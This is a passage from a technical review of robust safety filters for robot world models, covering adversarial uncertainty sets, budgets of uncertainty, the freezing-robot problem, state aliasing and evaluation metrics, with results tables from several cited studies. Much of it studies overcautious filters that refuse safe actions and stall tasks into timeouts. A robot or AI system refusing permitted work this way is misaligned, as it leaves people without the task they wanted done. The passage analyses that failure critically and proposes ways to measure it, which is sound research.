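The inner minimum involves only one state and one action, so the program can solve it independently of the adversary's choices elsewhere. It starts from a guess for $v$ and repeatedly applies the equation to every state. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. This is dynamic programming, and the robust safety recursion has the same form.

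With a coupled set, the worst choice for one state may rule out the worst choice for another, so the program can't solve the states separately. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard. The proof uses a set for which computing this return would also determine whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once, and no fast general method is known for that problem.

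The shortcut lets the adversary combine choices that could not occur together in a real system. In one of Seo and Bajcsy's simulations, a robot arm tilts one block so that another slides off it onto a third. The simulator draws the sliding block's static friction coefficient from between 0.2 and 0.8 and keeps it fixed for the episode. Their uncertainty set is rectangular, so its definition allows the adversary to make the block slippery at one moment and sticky at the next.

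Suppose a robot needs 10 seconds to carry a slippery block safely and 2 seconds to pour it, but 2 seconds to carry a sticky block and 10 seconds to pour it. The job takes 12 seconds either way. A step-wise adversary makes the block slippery while the robot carries it and sticky while the robot pours it, which gives 20 seconds. With a deadline of 15 seconds, the planner rejects a plan that always finishes on time.

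A world model may avoid some of this error if its latent state retains information from earlier frames. Once an imagined block has slid easily, the model may keep predicting that it will. But the adversary can still push against that prediction at every step, and before the block moves, the latent state holds no record of how it slides.

The extra caution guarantees that the planner never underestimates how bad the worst case in a coupled set can be. Letting the choices in that set vary independently produces a rectangular set that contains the whole coupled set, so the rectangular set's worst case is at least as bad. Seo and Bajcsy prove that their exact robust value never overstates safety for any dynamics inside the set.

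They also bound how far the adversary can lower the value. With safety values between −1 and 1 and a KL limit of $\epsilon$, the adversary can shift the expected next value by at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ in one step. Over a whole plan the bound is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sqrt{2\epsilon}.$$

The multiplier is 19 for a discount factor of 0.95, used for the blocks, and 9,999 for 0.9999, the final setting for the car. The true effect may be much smaller than the bound. Two values can't differ by more than 2, so with a multiplier of 9,999, the bound is almost uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is tiny.

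### How one false failure spreads backwards

*When World Models Lie* (2026), a paper on safety filters, warns that errors in a world model can propagate into the learned safety value. The recursion does this by design, since its purpose is to carry failures back to earlier states. If each allowed prediction gives a definite next state, the unsafe region grows like this:

$$U_0 = \{\text{failed states}\}, \qquad U_{k+1} = U_k \cup \{z : \text{for every } a, \text{ some allowed } z' \text{ lies in } U_k\}.$$

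A state joins the region if the adversary can force the robot from that state into the region. The rule treats real and false failures alike, so if the model wrongly allows a failure at one state, the error spreads to every earlier state from which the robot cannot avoid that state.

Under the steering flip the car cannot move sideways, but suppose a faulty uncertainty set lets it slip 1.5 cm per step. One step before the car passes the disc, this error makes it look unsafe only if it would actually clear the disc by less than 1.5 cm. Seven steps before, a car that would clear the disc by 10 cm looks unsafe, and forty steps before, so does one that would clear it by nearly 60 cm. The controller cannot steer away, because the adversary can also reverse its turns. A test that compares one predicted step with one real step would show an error of only 1.5 cm.

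Keeping rollouts short may not stop worst cases from adding up. Seo and Bajcsy's imagined rollouts for the car last at most 50 steps, but each update of the safety value uses the estimated value of the next state, so over many updates a failure can affect the values of states more than 50 steps earlier.

Discounting does contain it. In training, they replace the recursion by a version that mixes in the present failure margin:

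$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \min_{f_z^d \in \mathcal{F}(z,a)} \mathbb{E}_{z' \sim f_z^d}[V(z')]\Big\}.$$

Suppose acceptable states have a margin of 1 and failed states −1, and the adversary can force a false failure in $k$ steps. The value is then $1 - 2\gamma^{k}$, which is zero or below when $\gamma^{k} \ge 0.5$. With a discount factor of 0.95, the false failure makes states up to 13 steps back count as unsafe, and with 0.9999, states up to about 6,900 steps back. A lower discount factor also shortens the warning of real failures, so at 0.95 a robot that needs 20 steps' warning would not get it.

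### Limiting how often things go wrong

One remedy is to limit how many bad events the planner assumes will happen. Bertsimas and Sim introduced such a limit, called a budget of uncertainty, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Their method protects a constraint against at most $\Gamma$ of its $n$ uncertain numbers taking their worst values at once. If the numbers vary independently and symmetrically, the chance that the constraint fails anyway is at most $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$.

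For the car, a budget of 20 full pushes in 40 steps reduces the worst drift from 60 cm to 30 cm. The chance of a larger final drift in that direction is at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. For uniform pushes, the true chance is far smaller, since 30 cm is more than five standard deviations. The bound doesn't apply in a steady wind, where a drift of more than 30 cm would be common.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu brought the idea to Markov decision processes in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), where the system may depart from its nominal behaviour only a limited number of times. A program can enforce this by adding the number of remaining departures to the state. For the steering flip, with $k$ flips left,

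$$V(z,k) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \min\big\{V(z_{\text{normal}},\,k),\; V(z_{\text{flipped}},\,k-1)\big\}\Big\},$$

and once $k$ reaches zero only the normal outcome remains. At a flip rate of 0.2, five flips or fewer occur in 99.4% of ten-step stretches. With a budget of five, the worst result of ten full right turns is that the car ends up pointing the way it started, instead of 36 degrees to the left.

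The extra computation is modest. Seo and Bajcsy's grid has 50 points in each of three dimensions, or 125,000 states, and a budget of five requires six copies of it. Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalised the method to $k$-rectangular sets, in which the adversary's earlier choices can affect its later options, but only by leaving it with one of at most $k$ menus of options. Adding the current menu to the state multiplies the number of states by up to $k$.

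A budget can also make a planner overconfident. If flips are independent, a sixth is as likely after five flips as it was before, but the planner now assumes the steering is perfect. Allowing at most five flips in any ten consecutive steps would fix this, but it requires tracking the last nine outcomes, which takes a few hundred copies of the grid. The controller also has to detect each flip. It can do this for a car by comparing the heading with the command, but a robot holding an egg has no equally simple way to check for oil.

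A latent world model has no separate variable for a flip, so a planner using one could instead cap the total KL divergence of a rollout. With a cap of 6.9, the adversary could not make an event certain if the model gave it a probability below about one in 1,000. At a flip rate of 0.2, it could therefore make four flips certain, but not ten. The planner would have to track only one extra number, how much of the cap remains, but the cap would be only as good as the model's probabilities.

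### Tying the steps to a shared cause

Counting bad events doesn't capture an unknown that stays fixed, such as friction. A planner can reduce the adversary's freedom a little with an s-rectangular set. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) give the adversary one budget per state to divide among that state's actions. Their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than commercial solvers, and are often only a logarithmic factor slower than ordinary planning without an adversary.

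In the car example, an s-rectangular adversary could no longer wait for a turn command and then reverse it. If the controller turned left or right at random, the adversary could not reliably cancel the turn without seeing it first. But this adversary still chooses separately in each state, so it can change the friction from one step to the next.

Another option is to write down how the unknown parameters affect each transition. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) gives the example of a Mars rover that communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance of successful communication is $v_1\theta_1 + v_2\theta_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are known weights that depend on the position, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the channels' unknown reliabilities. Data from one position therefore narrow the range of possible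 success chances at all the others.

Planning against the resulting coupled set is too hard, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge it into rectangular sets that are easier to solve. One version lets the adversary pick new reliabilities for each state and action, but only from values that fit all the data. A looser and usually faster version computes the range of each distinct formula, such as the rover's chance of success at one position, and treats the ranges as independent. Every enlarged set still contains the true system with the same confidence, 99.9% in their tests. The table gives each method's bounds on the performance of the truly optimal policy, computed from the same 100,000 simulated runs per task.

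| Task | Ranges estimated separately | Ranges narrowed by shared parameters | New parameters for each state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, smallest version (success probability) | 0 to 0.797, in 92 s | 0.488 to 0.515, in 115 s | no result in 2 hours |
| Aircraft, largest version (success probability) | 0.628 to 0.920, in 688 s | 0.754 to 0.850, in 883 s | 0.769 to 0.838, in 4,464 s |
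| Parallel betting, middle version (expected reward) | 26.4 to 40.6, in 3 s | 31.1 to 32.9, in 6 s | 31.1 to 32.8, in 117 s |

For the rover, using shared parameters instead of separate ranges raised the guaranteed chance of success from zero to 48.8% and took 25% more computing time. Almost all of the improvement came from combining the data. Letting the adversary choose new parameters at each state lowered the guarantee only slightly in these tasks once the data had narrowed the choice. It could lower the guarantee much more with less data, or with an unknown as variable as the blocks' friction.

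Computing the narrowed ranges for all 185,209 distinct formulas in the largest betting task took longer than the two-hour limit. If no parameter values fit all the data, the method returns an empty set, which is evidence that the assumed formulas are wrong.

Some coupled sets allow exact dynamic programming. In an $r$-rectangular set, every transition is a known mixture of $r$ unknown distributions, and the adversary chooses those $r$ distributions instead of each transition separately. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, outside such special cases, finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard even when the adversary only picks one model from a finite list. Earlier papers had claimed that a form of gradient descent solves such problems efficiently. The paper refutes this with an example that has two models and three states,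 where the method can get stuck near a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 when another policy achieves 0.1.

Exact answers can also be hard to compute for rectangular sets, though approximate ones are much easier to get. Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, study (s,a)-rectangular sets that limit the distance from the nominal probabilities. With a fixed discount factor, they find efficient exact algorithms when the distance is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change. For ordinary Euclidean distance, the exact problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given integer, for which they know of no polynomial-time algorithm.

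Methods based on shared parameters are hard to apply to robots that plan from camera images. Schnitzer and colleagues' method requires formulas linking each transition to the unknown parameters, and the algorithms for $r$-rectangular sets require known mixture weights. With a simulator that has a friction setting, a planner can hold friction fixed for a whole rollout and compare a candidate plan's outcomes under, say, 20 values. A latent world model trained only on images and actions has no friction setting.

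## How imagined failures reduce task success

An imagined failure costs nothing until the robot acts on it. It then disrupts safety filters and sample-and-verify in different ways.

### From a false alarm to a timeout

A filter chooses its fallback action only by safety value, which does not measure progress towards the goal. For example, an arm can avoid dropping an egg by holding the spatula level indefinitely, without ever completing the task. Each false alarm therefore replaces a step towards the goal with one chosen without regard to the goal, which may lead away from it. The task policy does not account for the filter, so it usually proposes the same movement again, and the filter blocks it again.

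Suppose the robot must tilt the spatula to 20 degrees for the egg to slide off, but an impossible imagined failure makes every tilt above 12 degrees look unsafe. The task policy adds one degree per step, and the fallback removes one whenever the tilt goes above 12. The spatula stays near 12 degrees until time runs out, and the egg never slides off.

False alarms scattered over a run only slow the robot down, up to a point. If a share $q$ of the steps trigger the fallback, and each fallback action undoes one step of progress, a task of $T$ steps takes about

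$$\frac{T}{(1-q)-q} = \frac{T}{1-2q}.$$

The task takes 25% longer when $q$ is 10% and twice as long when $q$ is 25%. At 50%, the robot makes no progress.

The location of the false alarms also matters. A filter that wrongly flags only 1% of safe states will stop every attempt if that 1% covers the moment when the egg starts to slide, because every successful run passes through it. Another filter might wrongly flag 20% of safe states without stopping any attempts, if those states all lie in corners of the table that the robot never visits.

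A less conservative fallback can limit the loss of task success. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compares a fallback that maximises the safety value with one that gives up some safety margin to stay close to the proposed action. The second had equal or higher task success in six of eight settings. It also took more computation, and one version needed over four times the 50 milliseconds available per step.

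### When every candidate appears to fail

Sample-and-verify can tolerate pessimism that lowers every score equally. But an unrestrained adversary can lower a good candidate's score much further than a bad one's, which is already near the bottom of the scale, so the gap between them closes.

Suppose two candidates differ by $\Delta$ in predicted cost, and each prediction has an independent normal error with standard deviation $s$. The chance of choosing the better candidate is $\Phi\big(\Delta/(\sqrt{2}\,s)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.25$ and a gap of 1, the better candidate is chosen 99.8% of the time. If pessimism shrinks the gap to 0.1, that drops to 61%, and with no gap it is 50%.

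When its values are uninformative, sample-and-verify chooses at random among the task policy's own proposals, so it succeeds about as often as the policy would unaided. The robot still acts, whereas a filter with equally uninformative values may stop it altogether. Sample-and-verify can do worse than random if the false failures are imagined mainly for actions that do something. If the egg leaps off the spatula in every imagined tilt, the planner will choose the candidate that tilts least.

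Seo and Bajcsy observed this loss of discrimination on their real arm, where the candidates came from π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. Without a constraint against OOD states, the adversary generated imagined failures even for safe candidates. The planner's cost function included success and progress scores from a vision-language model, but these were not an independent check because they were based on images decoded from the same false futures. Nominal predictions also separated the candidates poorly, because they made risky ones look safe. Seo and Bajcsy show these results in example images and report no measurement of how close together the scores were.

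Xu and colleagues measured a similar effect without an adversary. In one test, they labelled all altered action sequences as failures, including 580 that had succeeded, and trained a model on them. The average value of successful sequences fell to 0.147, below the threshold of 0.5. On held-out sequences, the average gap between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 with correct labels.

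### Pouring a block with unknown friction

Seo and Bajcsy tested how false failures affect the task in their block simulation. A robot arm picks up an orange block with a green block on top, then tilts it so that the green block slides onto a blue one without falling off. For each run, the simulator draws the green block's mass (0.8 to 1.2 kg), dynamic friction (0.1 to 0.5) and bounciness (0.05 to 0.3), along with the static friction described earlier. It also shifts the blocks by up to 2 cm along each axis. The robot receives two camera images and its joint positions, but none of the physical settings.

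The filter's world model was trained on about 3,000 recorded runs, including failures. One task policy was trained for reward inside a separate world model, using the DreamerV3 algorithm. The other was a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, and was trained on 500 successful runs. Each policy ran for 2,000 rollouts with random starting positions and physics.

The table compares four arrangements. The constrained adversary is LUCID, which penalises imagined states unlike the training data. The unconstrained adversary lacks that penalty. Timeouts are runs that neither succeeded nor failed.

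| Task policy | Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Failure in runs where the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | None | 44% | 54% | 2% | – |
| DreamerV3 | Nominal | 45% | 54% | 1% | 82% |
| DreamerV3 | Unconstrained adversary | 0% | 43% | 57% | 43% |
| DreamerV3 | Constrained adversary | 73% | 19% | 8% | 20% |
| Diffusion | None | 55% | 42% | 3% | – |
| Diffusion | Nominal | 56% | 40% | 4% | 71% |
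| Diffusion | Unconstrained adversary | 0% | 11% | 89% | 11% |
| Diffusion | Constrained adversary | 63% | 24% | 13% | 27% |

With the diffusion policy, the over-pessimistic, unconstrained adversary cut safety failures from 42% to 11%, less than half the constrained adversary's rate, but the robot never poured the block. With the DreamerV3 policy, the robot again never succeeded, and it still had safety failures in 43% of runs, more than twice as often as with the constrained adversary.

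One imagined rollout shows where the caution came from. The orange block is tilted and the arm is still. The nominal prediction shows no failure. With the constrained adversary, the green block slides off, as it might with low friction. With the unconstrained adversary, it falls in a physically impossible way.

The 43% of failures may come from how the fallback is trained, though Seo and Bajcsy don't identify a cause. The fallback trains against the same adversary as the safety value. If the adversary can make the block fall whatever the arm does, all actions get similarly low values, and the fallback has little to learn from. The filter would then replace the actions of a policy that succeeds 44% of the time with nearly arbitrary ones, while a loose block is balanced on another.

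The task policy must still have had some influence, because both policies would have failed equally often if the filter had taken over at the first step of every run. Perhaps the DreamerV3 policy more often moved the blocks into positions the fallback could not recover from.

### Replaying the same actions under different physics

A task policy can react to what happens, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the physics. Seo and Bajcsy therefore replayed the actions from 100 successful runs by a human operator, repeating each run from the same starting position under 20 physics settings.

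| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Recordings with no failure in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 47% | 20% | 10% |
| Nominal | 31% | 40% | 29% | 11% |
| Unconstrained adversary | 5% | 6% | 89% | 90% |
| Constrained adversary | 34% | 11% | 55% | 77% |

The last column favours the unconstrained adversary, although 89% of its runs timed out. A robot that never moved would score 100%.

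The constrained adversary cut failures by 36 percentage points but raised success by only one point, because most of the prevented failures became timeouts. The test probably explains part of this. Once the filter moves the arm off its recorded path, the remaining recorded actions no longer fit the situation, whereas a live policy could adapt.

In another test, Seo and Bajcsy kept the physics constant, collected about 3,000 new runs and retrained everything. The robot still could not see small differences in a block's angle or position, and the world model still made errors. With the DreamerV3 policy, the constrained adversary gave 81% success and 18% failure, compared with 60% and 39% for the nominal filter. With the diffusion policy, it gave 66% and 25%, compared with 57% and 35%. The unconstrained adversary gave 0% success and 0% failure with both policies. Its over-pessimism prevented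 almost all failures, but practically every run timed out.

### The freezing robot

Mobile robots in crowds had the same problem long before researchers applied safety filters to latent world models. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres, although a safe path usually exists.

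Uncertainty about where pedestrians will move is an obvious possible cause of reduced task success. If a planner predicts each pedestrian's movement separately, the region where that person might be grows with every second it looks ahead, until the regions together block the way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this the uncertainty explosion. Many researchers therefore tried to predict individual pedestrians' movements more precisely.

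Trautman (2013) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, that a planner that treats people's future paths as fixed will find no way through a dense enough crowd, even if it knows those paths exactly. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, until no gap remains. Real people get through because they make room for one another. A planner that leaves out this response predicts collisions with people who would have stepped aside.

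His remedy was to predict the robot and the crowd together. Each person $i$, and the robot, first gets a separate distribution over smooth paths $f_i$, given the observations $z$. An interaction term then makes close approaches unlikely:

$$p(f_R, f_1, \ldots, f_n \mid z) \;\propto\; \prod_i p(f_i \mid z)\; \prod_{i<j} \prod_t \left(1 - \alpha\, e^{-d_{ij}(t)^2 / 2h^2}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}(t)$ is the distance between two agents at time $t$, $h$ sets how much room they keep, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. If $\alpha$ is 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two agents are in the same spot and close to 1 when they are far apart. In the most probable joint future, everybody then gives way a little, and the robot follows its own part of that future. If someone doesn't give way, new observations soon outweigh the assumption that they would, and the robot goes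 around.

Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, with a robot that had to travel 6 metres. He stopped a run and counted it as unsafe when a collision seemed imminent. The planner without cooperation had 80 unsafe runs out of 126 (63%), and the full cooperative planner had 21 out of 108 (19%). Since he designed the cooperative planner and decided when to stop each run, his judgement could have influenced the counts, but the difference is large. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the cooperative planner was unsafe in all five runs.

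Overcaution created danger here. When the planner without cooperation found no path through the crowd, it often sent the robot along the wall, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting things. A simpler planner, which only adjusted the robot's speed along a straight line, froze, making almost no progress until the crowd thinned to about 0.55 people per square metre.

Later researchers tried other remedies. In crowds of up to one person per square metre, *Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers it away from those zones without relying on their cooperation. In *L2B* (2020), the robot can address the people around it to clear a path.

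Recent planners still have this problem. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) reports no collisions in 300 trials, but timeouts rose from 7% in sparse crowds to 59% in dense ones. It attributes the timeouts to a cost function that gives too much weight to predicted risks, which differs from the classical case where no clear path exists. If the other 41% of dense trials reached the goal, the planner still did better than the baseline despite the timeouts, since the baseline succeeded in only 18%.

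### Which measures to report together

Researchers should report success, failure and timeout rates, which together account for every run. If only failures are counted, a robot that does nothing scores well, and the unconstrained adversary would rank first in the fixed-physics test. Reporting only success rates would hide the constrained adversary's main effect in the replays, where failures fell from 47% to 11% while success hardly changed.

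Timeout rates depend on the time limit and the difficulty of the test. *HiCrowd* (2026) sets the limit at three times the straight-line travel time, while *TASC* (2026) sets it at 20 seconds. *TASC* also counts only the first episode in each of 10,000 parallel simulations. Counting every episode that finished within a fixed period would understate the timeout rate, because it would over-represent short episodes, and crashes are often short. Crowd density also affects timeout rates, but *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities.

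Average completion time can hide freezing because it usually covers only successful runs. Trautman's planner without cooperation had respectable times, mainly because it finished when the crowd happened to leave an opening. *HiCrowd* also reports the share of time steps at which the robot's velocity is zero. This measure detects a robot that stands still but not one that keeps moving back and forth, like the wavering spatula.

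False alarms are harder to count, because researchers have to know what would have happened without the filter. A simulator can help by replaying the unfiltered actions under many physics settings. In Seo and Bajcsy's replays, 10 of the 100 recordings never failed without a filter, so interventions in those runs were probably false alarms. The replays cannot confirm this, because they used only 20 settings, and an action that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of not failing in any of them.

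The failure rate after intervention depends on when the filter intervenes as well as on whether the fallback helps. With the DreamerV3 policy, the nominal filter's rate of 82% looks far worse than the constrained adversary's 20%. But only 54% of all the nominal filter's runs failed, so it can have intervened in at most about two thirds of its runs, presumably those already in trouble. The constrained adversary triggered interventions more often and earlier, including in some runs that might have succeeded without them.

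Seo and Bajcsy also report how much the learned safety value rises after an intervention. In the fixed-physics test with the DreamerV3 policy, this gain was slightly higher for the unconstrained adversary (0.29) than for the constrained one (0.27), though the robot never completed the task. Evaluations therefore need to report outcomes from the simulator or the real world alongside any gain in a learned score.

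A useful measure for sample-and-verify is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing. After Xu and colleagues retrained their model on verified failures, this chance rose from 0.495 to 0.743 on LIBERO-Goal, but false alarms at the fixed threshold also rose, from 31% to 38%. The model could thus become better at ranking candidates and worse at filtering them, although the better ranking had no statistically established benefit when the robot chose among several candidates.

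One filter can also raise more false alarms than another just because its threshold is stricter. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) controls for this by calibrating three designs to the same bound on accepted failures and comparing how many cases each refuses.

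## Refusals caused by what the model cannot distinguish

A robot can also refuse safe actions because its latent state leaves out the fact that makes them safe. If the encoder gives a safe and an unsafe situation the same latent state, a filter that reads only that state cannot reliably refuse actions in the unsafe situation without also refusing them in the safe one. To an observer, the robot looks just as overcautious as one with an unrestrained adversary.

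### An opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The arm was not supposed to spill more than five grains. One world model received only camera images, and another also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. For each proposed sequence of actions, the model predicted the result and a classifier estimated the probability of a spill. If the probability reached a threshold, the arm carried out a fallback instead.

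Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to calibrate both thresholds, so that each filter would accept about 12% of the actions that cause a spill. The camera-only model had given many of these spills a low probability, so its threshold had to be much stricter, at 2% compared with 24% for the model with touch. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the arm pour 14% of the time. With an empty bottle, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%.

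That 18% is about what one would expect if the camera images revealed nothing about the contents. Full and empty bottles would then get the same range of scores, and any threshold would accept the same share of both:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{safe}) = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{unsafe}) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 12%, the filter would have to refuse at least 88% of the pours from an empty bottle. It refused 82%, a shortfall that chance could explain in 50 trials.

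This filter has no adversary, and if it had one, restricting it would not help. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, so an accurate camera-only model should predict roughly even odds of a spill when the bottle is tilted steeply. As with a steering flip at even odds, an adversary could make the spill certain within a modest KL limit, and the imagined spill would resemble those in the training data. A limit tight enough to exclude that spill would also exclude it when the bottle is full.

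The robot refuses because it cannot tell that the bottle is empty, so it guards against a spill that cannot happen. Its caution is justified given the information it has. It needs better information, because less pessimism would make it spill more rice.

### Where the information gets lost

The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem state aliasing and gives three possible causes. The sensors may not capture the relevant fact, the encoder may drop it, or the model may fail to combine what it received over time. The remedy depends on the cause. The bottle example requires another sensor, but adding one would not help if the images already contain the fact and the encoder drops it.

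An encoder can drop important facts because training for prediction does not require it to keep them. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove this for linear systems. Suppose the physical state has a part $x_u$ that grows unless a controller corrects it, and a part $x_s$ that dies away by itself and does not depend on $x_u$:

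$$x_s' = A_s x_s + B_s a.$$

An encoder that outputs only $x_s$ can predict its own next output perfectly, even though it has discarded the part that needs control. Training usually includes a term that stops the encoder from giving every image the same latent state, but $x_s$ varies enough to satisfy that term.

Toso and colleagues also trained models on images of a cart balancing a pole. A standard linear controller built on the ordinary model failed in all ten trials. They then trained a model to infer the actions taken between the first and last latent states of a sequence, and the same type of controller built on this model succeeded in all ten. Planners that search over whole action sequences did well with both models, so the ordinary encoder had kept at least some of the information needed for control.

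### Cells and overlap

A filter that must never accept an unsafe state has to reject every latent state that an unsafe physical state maps to. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe part of a latent space by the same rule. The filter therefore also rejects any safe physical state that maps to the same latent state as an unsafe one.

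Recorded data rarely contain two identical latent states, so *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* groups similar ones. It divides the latent space into regions and the actions into bins, and a cell is one region combined with one bin. Each recorded transition falls into a cell and has a label, which is unsafe if the fallback could not prevent a failure after the action. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions, the overlap is

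$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded unsafe transition must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, including all $a_j$ safe transitions in that cell. It therefore refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe transitions. This bound cannot be improved, because a filter that refuses only those cells refuses exactly that share.

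| Cell | Safe transitions | Unsafe transitions | Filter must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 | no |
| B | 30 | 1 | yes |
| C | 20 | 9 | yes |

In this example the filter must refuse cells B and C, which contain 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%. If the filter is allowed to accept one of the ten unsafe transitions, it can accept cell B and refuse only 20% of the safe ones. A few unsafe transitions can therefore raise the overlap greatly, and a filter with a small permitted error rate may refuse a much smaller share of safe transitions than the overlap.

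The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 100% if one cell holds all the data and zero if every transition has its own cell. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it does not predict how often a deployed filter will refuse.

### Three filters in a maze

The same paper tests three designs on a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block, placed at random in each episode, appears in the camera images but not in the separate readings of the ball's position and velocity. The filter checks five pushes at a time, and if it refuses them, the ball brakes. The pushes are unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during them or during the braking that follows.

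The first filter reads the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second reads the latent state of a world model also trained to predict the safety labels. The third has its own encoder, trained only on the safety labels, while the planner keeps using the ordinary world model. Conformal calibration set all three to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. The table also includes a reference filter that reads the full simulator state, including the block's position.

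| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary latent state | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Latent state trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 72% | 6% | 1% |
| Full simulator state | – | 26% | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |

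The separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two designs, and with it the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter. The filter mostly turned collisions into stops. Among episodes with a reachable goal, the share that ended in a collision fell from 28% without the filter to about 6% with it, but 22% of the filtered episodes ended with the ball stopped short of the goal.

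The experiment used 600 pairs of scenes to check whether each latent state recorded the block. The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the ordinary latent state treated both scenes the same way in every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the jointly trained latent state classified both scenes correctly in 10% of the pairs, and the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86%.

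Losing the block also made the filter less safe where the block mattered. With the ordinary latent state, the filter accepted 1.8% of all unsafe actions, in line with its calibration, but 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe only because of the block. With the separate encoder, it accepted 2.9% of those actions.

It is not certain why the ordinary encoder dropped the block. The encoder was trained to predict the next latent state and recover the actions. Because the block is fixed in place, its position probably helped little with either task.

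The ranking by overlap holds with half or twice as many latent regions. Across these settings, the overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.54 for the separate encoder and from 0.78 to 1.00 for the other two designs. The difference in refusals depends more on the calibration. When the filters were allowed to accept at most 0.2% of unsafe actions, they refused 67%, 64% and 28% of safe ones, in the order of the table. When they were allowed to accept up to 20%, all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

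Lost information cannot explain all of these refusals. The filter given the full simulator state, which omits nothing, still refused 26% of safe actions, more than the filter with the separate encoder. Some representations must be easier for a small classifier to learn from.

The experiment covers one environment and one world model, and the first two designs come from a single training run each. In the planning test, the separate encoder used the classifier trained with it, while the other designs used a classifier trained afterwards. The calibration used random actions, so its 2% bound may not hold for actions that a planner chooses. The best design had more wall contacts than the other two, about nine in 150 episodes compared with one or none. The ball may have hit more walls partly because the filter let it travel further.

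### Why prediction errors do not reveal the loss

A model can predict its own latent states perfectly even when they leave out something vital. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows this with a simulated cart that balances a pole and must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or speed.

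They compared a cart that starts at rest in the centre of the track with one that starts 1.5 metres away and is already moving outwards. The first cart ran off one end after 9.0 seconds, and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds. The latent states, actions and prediction errors were the same throughout both runs, so no monitor that receives only these could tell the runs apart. This is a problem for methods that adjust a filter's caution to the gap between predicted and observed latent states, as *When World Models Lie* does, because a fact missing from both states cannot affect the gap.

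Mootz and colleagues instead estimate how much true safety varies among physical states with the same latent state. They trained 30 pairs of small encoders for the cart. One encoder in each pair had an extra training term that required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. On a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end, the extra term cut the median variation from 0.80 to 0.03. But it also raised the average prediction error from 0.96 to 1.29.

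Adding a safety term to the model's training worked for the cart but barely helped in the maze. The cart's encoders received the true physical state instead of images, and their safety term used an exact position instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. Either difference might explain the better result.

### Telling the two causes apart

None of these experiments compares the effects of lost information and implausible imagined worst cases in the same robot, so the diagnostic advice here is partly inference from their separate results.

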